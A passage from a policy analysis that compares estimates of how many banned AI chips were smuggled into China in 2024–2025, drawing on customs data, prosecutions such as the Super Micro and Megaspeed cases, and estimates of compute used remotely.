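| Both years, H100-equivalents | – | 452 (194–1,345) | 663 (294–1,593) |

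Epoch's chip counts are fairly close to Grunewald and Fist's. For 2025, Epoch's count is 30 per cent higher, but its estimate of computing power is 54 per cent higher because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were B200s or B300s. For 2024, Epoch assumes fewer old A100s than Grunewald and Fist do.

ChinaTalk's two-year total counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS figure for 2024 as one H100-equivalent, although about a third of them were A100s in the CNAS model. Epoch converts the same chips to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would make ChinaTalk's total 415,000.

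The three estimates share sources, so their similarity is not strong evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch borrows the CNAS ranges for sellers, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. The estimates can also change a lot when one new case appears. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was eleven times as high.

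Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper also gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as well as small shell companies. These cloud companies would buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, keep some and send the rest to China. This method now dominates Epoch's list. Prosecutors describe something similar at Company-1, and US officials suspect it at Megaspeed. If the accusations are true, the CNAS median for 2024 was probably too low, although many of the chips in those two cases moved in 2025.

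After Grunewald and Fist's paper came out, Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that smuggling seemed unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American cloud companies. Epoch's own later estimate mostly supports this, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million chips over two years.

### The evidence of autumn 2026

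New evidence since April supports both higher and lower estimates. The most useful is Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 and so doesn't require a detection rate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling through Malaysia would produce such a gap, because only the exporter has a reason to misdeclare the servers.

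At $400,000 for eight chips, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for 64,000 chips, about a seventh of Epoch's median of 466,000. Higher prices on the Chinese side would lower that number. The gap may also include ordinary servers or differences in how the two countries record trade, and prosecutors probably already know about some of the machines. The gap is still good evidence that one country alone could account for tens of thousands of chips.

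The Information reported a much larger figure. As Grunewald recounts, two unnamed people who know Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, said that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about 50% more than the total on Epoch's list. Nobody has established how many of these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases or how many moved after 2025. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

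If the claim is true, the 240,000 chips could be most of the about 300,000 that Epoch's median already includes beyond those on the list. Analysts should therefore raise the detection rate along with the known total, rather than simply add 240,000 to the median. The bottom of the range would become much harder to defend, since 240,000 chips are equivalent to at least 240,000 H100s unless many were A100s, and to more if some were Blackwells.

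The number of untraced Megaspeed chips may have fallen. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 imported chips. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many were in each place. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but Grunewald reports that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Until Nvidia publishes serial numbers, Epoch's assumption that between zero and 50,000 chips are untraced seems right, perhaps with more weight now on numbers near zero.

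New evidence supports the upper half of Epoch's range for Super Micro. Grunewald writes that the servers reportedly went to OBON, a Bangkok firm, and would have needed more than 100 megawatts, when Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. It seems unlikely that most of the servers were running in Thailand.

The newer prosecutions matter less for the total. At $50,000 per chip, the $300 million of servers in the Earthmade case would hold about 6,000 chips, and the 74 servers in the Keelung case would hold 592. Seizures are smaller still. In October 2026 Malaysian officers stopped $12.2 million of servers on their way between two other Asian countries, with papers that described them as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At the same price, that shipment would hold about 240 chips,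 as many as would enter China every eight hours if smuggling continued at Epoch's median rate for 2025.

The autumn's evidence makes a total near 290,000 less likely than it seemed in April, but gives little reason to move the median far. The trade gap and the Bangkok power figures support this conclusion most strongly. The figure of 240,000 chips would be better supported if someone produced shipping records for them.

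### Chips that never entered China

Epoch's estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out remote access, such as INF Tech's use of the racks in Jakarta. Because it counts arrivals, it also includes chips that have since broken down. Nvidia does not repair smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk tried to count the remotely used chips as well, and found more of them than in any other category:

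| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents, median |
|---|---|
| Used remotely from China | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million |

The remote figure ranges from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and ChinaTalk calls it the most uncertain of all. It comes from another simulation based on known projects, such as a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs because of the delay over long distances. That seems mistaken, since chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and engineers in China can wait a fraction of a second for a reply.

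Customs records don't help estimate how many chips were never traced. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* introduces a database that uses these records to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. It estimates that China has about 10 per cent of the computing power, including chips made there. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Johor count towards Malaysia's share.

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Reclassifying chips from one group to the other doesn't change how much computing power Chinese companies can use. For example, if Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are all in Southeast Asia and Alibaba is renting them, they drop out of the smuggling estimate, but Alibaba can still use them.
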